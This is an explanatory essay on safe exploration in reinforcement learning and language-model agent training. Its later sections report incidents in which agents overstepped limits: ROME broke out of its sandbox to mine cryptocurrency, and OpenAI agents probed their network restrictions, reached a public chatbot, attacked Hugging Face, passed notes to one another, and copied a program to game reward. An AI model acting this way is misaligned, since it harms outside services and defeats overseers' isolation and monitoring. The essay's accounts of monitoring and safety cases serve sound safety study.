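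The algorithm also has to be given L and the amount of noise, and it assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It is less cautious when more rounds are planned. The trusted region is twice as wide for a trillion rounds as for a million, although a longer horizon doesn't make a fatal accident more acceptable.

### Keeping other goals achievable

An agent that explores carefully can still do permanent damage if its assumed objective is wrong. People may notice the error and correct it, but that won't repair equipment the agent has already broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

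The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get by taking action a and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is its ordinary reward and λ sets its level of caution.

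Suppose a robot can reach its goal two steps sooner by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck. If the robot does nothing, three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 10 and 20. If it pushes the crate, they are worth 4, 10 and 18. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, or 20% of the original 40. With λ = 0.67, pushing the crate lowers the robot's reward by about 0.13. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.996, arriving two steps sooner gains less than 0.01, so the robot goes around the crate.

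The designers don't need to include the correct goal among the auxiliary ones. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Protecting many auxiliary goals is therefore likely to protect the correct one too. In the experiments, the auxiliary goals were random rewards for different states, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

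The penalty also counts changes that make goals easier to achieve. Otherwise, it would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, since staying on helps with almost any goal.

A penalty for side effects also depends on what the agent compares the world with. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it may interfere with changes it didn't cause. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to cancel the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

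Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a moving pallet. They compared AUP with *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
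|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without planning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

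Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the better comparison and penalised gains. The results are therefore better evidence for these two choices than for using random auxiliary goals instead of reachability.

AUP without planning fails the off-switch test because the effect is delayed. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1 instead of 250. The planning version avoids this by simulating several steps of doing nothing after each action, but in these tests it had a perfect model of the environment.

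A large λ can also stop the agent from doing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and makes every auxiliary goal impossible, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

AUP didn't make exploration safe in these experiments. To learn the values of the auxiliary goals, the agent acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes and partly at random for another 2,000. Turner and colleagues focus on what the final policy does, and say that their method should be compatible with methods for safe training. Without such a method or a simulator, a physical robot would have to trap a crate to learn that crates can get stuck.

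AUP can penalise actions that prevent harm. In a moving car, doing nothing may lead to a crash, so AUP would penalise steering to safety as a large change compared with doing nothing. The penalty can also miss harm that leaves no lasting change, such as causing someone brief pain, because every other goal may remain just as achievable afterwards.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

If the mentor in the trap example gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking and following the answer gives 5.85 − 4.5e. With e = 10%, this is 5.40, still more than the 5 from always taking K. But the agent then has a 7% chance of falling into the trap, the same as with the faulty test. If the mentor is wrong more than about 19% of the time, the agent does better by never asking.

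The formal guarantees have the same weakness. An agent that only has to match its mentor may inherit the mentor's risk of catastrophe. Kosoy's agent could increase that risk, because it counts an action as safe if the mentor has any chance of taking it. If the mentor had a one-in-a-billion chance of taking an action that leads into a trap, Kosoy's assumption would be broken. The agent could then learn to treat that action as safe and take it whenever it seemed best.

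Critics also doubt that a mentor could judge dangers that depend on details of the agent's plan, especially when the mentor only approves or blocks the agent's actions. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to carry it out by accident. Having the mentor act may therefore be safer than having the mentor approve what the agent proposes.

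A slow answer does less harm if the agent has something safe to do in the meantime. If it can take K while it waits, it loses 0.15 on average for each extra round, and asking is still worthwhile with a wait of up to five rounds. If it has to stand idle, it loses 0.65 for each extra round, and asking is worthwhile only if the wait is at most one round. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres while a person takes five seconds to answer, so it needs a safe fallback even if the mentor is always right.

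Mentors also have limited time. Even in the one-dimensional case, the rate from Plaut and colleagues implies about 32,000 questions in a million rounds, or more than 500 hours of work at a minute per question. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning, but their model doesn't cover this.

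Too much caution can be as hard to correct as too little, because an agent that always takes K never gets evidence about U. Always taking K earns 50 over a hundred rounds, while an informed agent would average 65. Asking a reliable mentor one question raises the agent's expected total to 64.35, whether or not U contains a trap. Without a mentor or another safe way to test U, the agent can't tell whether its caution is preventing a disaster or only losing reward.

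## Exploration in the training of language-model agents

A language model writes text one token at a time, usually choosing each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. A language-model agent can also run programs, search the web and change files. Its exploration begins with the random choice of tokens, so it can try a sensible repair in one attempt at a task and a destructive command in another attempt at the same task.

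### Learning from a group of attempts

Developers commonly train these agents with *group-sampled policy gradients*, such as the GRPO method that Zhang and colleagues compared with BARL. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each change depends on the attempt's *advantage*:

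A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage takes the place of the return in the REINFORCE update.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

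If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. When an agent solves a task 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a success, compared with 47% of groups of 64. Developers therefore want attempts that vary enough for one to succeed.

In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If the one successful attempt in a group also deleted an unrelated file, the update makes that deletion more likely. The effects of such accidents tend to cancel out over many groups, but only if the accidents are as common in failed attempts as in successful ones.

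Because the attempts come from the agent's own policy, training mostly explores what the agent already finds plausible.

### How training reduces variety

Reinforcement can reduce the variety of behaviour that it depends on. Suppose an agent uses one correct method, A, in 20% of its attempts and another, B, in 2%, and fails in the rest. Training reinforces A ten times as often as B. In a simple policy whose only options are A, B and failure, following the average gradient until 99% of attempts succeed raises A to 98.4% and lowers B to 0.6%, even though B earned the full reward every time.

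Training lowered the agent's chance of using method B at least once in 100 attempts from 87% to 44%. This matters if B is the only method that works on some other problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). With one attempt per problem, trained models solved more problems than the models they started from, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Some of those extra successes may be lucky guesses. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) reports that the randomness of models' choices drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene, and that performance then levels off.

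### Exploration across episodes and within one

In the ten-round example, a policy might pick U first in 5% of games, and training might reinforce this choice whenever U yields a reward. In that case, the training process explores across episodes. A policy that always tries U first and then sticks with the better action explores within a single episode, because it uses what it learns during the same game.

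A language model can learn to explore within an episode, as the one that Rentschler and Roberts trained on slot machines did.

The two kinds of exploration need different precautions. Developers control exploration across episodes through the sampling method and the training environment, and it ends when training ends. Exploration within an episode is a skill that the agent keeps after deployment. Better predictions may let an agent avoid some dangerous random trials, but they also help it plan its own experiments.

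Some researchers reply that the distinction fades as episodes get longer. In one continuous episode, the agent just acts, learns and acts again. Defenders of the distinction largely accept this, but point out that such an agent, like the one that pursued green arrows, may still explore only how to reach its current goal and not what the goal should be.

### Exploring motives

Training may also explore an agent's reasons for acting. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model does from why it does it and how it perceives itself while doing it. They argue that reward determines the motives much less than it determines the actions.

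Suppose two attempts in a group of eight produce the same correct program. In one, the model writes it because the user needs a working program, and in the other because it will pass the tests. Both attempts have an advantage of +1.73, so the reward doesn't favour either motive. The motive that was more common at the start may displace the other, as method A displaced method B. The difference may not show in the model's behaviour until it gets a task with faulty tests.

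Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity as well as a danger. If developers block an action that earns high reward, they may encourage *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other goals. Changing the motives that a model explores might avoid this problem, because it need not deny the model any reward. They cite *inoculation prompting* as a hint that this can work. This technique tells a model during training that a normally undesirable shortcut is allowed, so the model may learn the shortcut without coming to see itself as a cheat.

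The argument assumes that training can strengthen a motive separately from the action it produces. Developers also can't observe a motive directly, and the same problem makes it hard to tell whether a trained policy pursues reward.

### ROME

Developers usually run an agent's attempts in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In *Let It Flow* (December 2025), Weixun Wang and colleagues reported that ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step computer tasks, had acted outside its sandbox.

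The first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It also diverted processors from training to mining.

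The prompts contained no instruction to do this, and the tasks did not require it. Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. In response, they built tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with examples of safe ways to complete them.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, although this evidence comes only from the developers. They are much weaker evidence of why the agent behaved this way. "Instrumental" suggests that mining served some further purpose, but the team's account doesn't identify one or show that these episodes earned more reward. The agent may have learned the actions from its training text or from the recorded attempts of stronger models, which it was also trained on. Training may also have reinforced them by accident after an early success. Measuring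 how often the agent did such things before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate these explanations.

### OpenAI's training runs in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the role of reward. It describes training runs that began in May and June for research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. In many of the environments, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or contact between agents, but some agents got both by misusing a shared service that supplied software.

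In one early case, according to CyberScoop, an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online. This made the task impossible, which OpenAI says it did not intend. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the shared service, but left a file of its own there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file.

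Such notes remained after an episode ended, so resets no longer kept the agents' attempts separate. One agent could use another's discovery without waiting for training to reinforce it. The distinction between exploring within an episode and exploring across episodes had become less clear, although the episodes were the same length as before.

OpenAI also found that agents in one run increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training reinforced this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents learned to do this when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and got a high reward. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight failed, copying would have the same advantage as an honest solution, +2.65.

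The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, happened in July 2026 during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluations measure a model's behaviour and do not normally update the model, so the intrusion was not exploration by a training process, though earlier training may have made it more likely.

The intrusion is also an example of a conjectured objective. Most of the agents already had the answer their task required. But they had read online that the grader also checked how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's grader didn't include the check, so the further attacks didn't raise their scores.

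The next incident, on 20 September, did happen in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The agent had to use a set of clues and a stored copy of the web to find information about a blog post's author. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried other search engines, without success. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's files for the answer. When that failed too, it tested its network restrictions, found a gap and reached a public chatbot.

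The agent first got the chatbot to answer a test question about the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions. In 14 of them it included clues from the task, and in the other four it asked how to get wider access.

OpenAI says the reward already penalised this behaviour. But training can penalise an action only after the agent takes it, and by then the questions had reached someone else's service, which resetting the episode can't undo. As with other constraints that training enforces through a penalty, training may produce a policy that obeys the rule only after earlier policies have broken it.

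### Whether "exploration" explains these actions

The question about France closely fits the definition of an exploratory action. The agent very probably knew the answer already and did not need it for the task, but a correct reply would show that the connection worked.

If the agent was exploring to complete its task, it should stop probing its network restrictions once its ordinary tools provide the answer. This explanation fits the evidence that agents learned to probe when their tools failed. Researchers could test it by giving the agent the same task with a working search tool. If the agent still probed the restrictions, it would more likely be following a habit or pursuing something else.

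But the need for information doesn't explain why the agent ignored a restriction to get it. Another agent with the same uncertainty could have reported that it couldn't find the answer. OpenAI treats getting around restrictions as misalignment.

Calling ROME's mining "exploration" explains little about it. The mining may have started as a random variation, but any unlikely action can start that way, and the team's account contains no evidence that it revealed anything useful for a task.

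The rewards for failure may explain some of the persistence. OpenAI lists hard tasks without a safe exit among the causes of the July incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Developers could give agents a small reward for honestly reporting that they are stuck. Riché and colleagues mention a similar proposal, which would let models report tasks that they could cheat on. Suppose an honest report gets 0.2, an ordinary failure gets 0, and a success or an undetected cheat gets 1. The advantages in a group of eight are then:

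| Other attempts in the group | Honest report | Undetected cheat | Each ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures | +2.65 | none in group | −0.38 |
| Six failures and one undetected cheat | +0.15 | +2.59 | −0.46 |

When no attempt in a group succeeds, an honest report of failure gets the same advantage as a full success would, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. But if the agent cheats undetected in one attempt, that attempt gets almost all of the reinforcement. The small reward for honest reports can also teach an agent to give up too soon. If it solves a task in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and training on those groups would favour giving up.

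### How OpenAI limits exploration in training

OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other training and evaluation jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

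Help Net Security also describes OpenAI's monitoring, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

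Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that on 20 September, monitoring detected the agent's behaviour in under 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

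On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

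The guidelines cover training data, isolation and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as repairing tasks that reward cheating, using capable models to test the sandbox, and keeping records that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to disguise its reasoning. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026) explains that, under the guidelines, a staff member from outside the training team looks for gaps in the argument and writes a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

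OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection limits harm only if the run then stops, and the run continued. A dissenting reviewer would therefore have to check whether an alert leads to the run being stopped, as well as whether monitoring raises the alert.

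Training resumed on 1 October. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that agents now work in an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where they can still browse and use applications. This is a version of the old advice to explore in a simulator. One drawback is that a stored copy will lack some of the pages agents need, and agents had learned to probe when their tools didn't work.

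During the pause, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to look for ways out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and these gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says they found no route that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors, so the isolation still depended on monitoring. OpenAI has since made repairs, although Diario TI notes that outside evaluators had not verified all of them. The company plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that it has not specified what those safeguards would be.

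OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment. OpenAI has built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control would have shortened the last step in September, but a person or an automatic rule still has to give the order.

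Such precautions delay a company's research while its competitors continue. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI had proposed shared standards that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. The first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.
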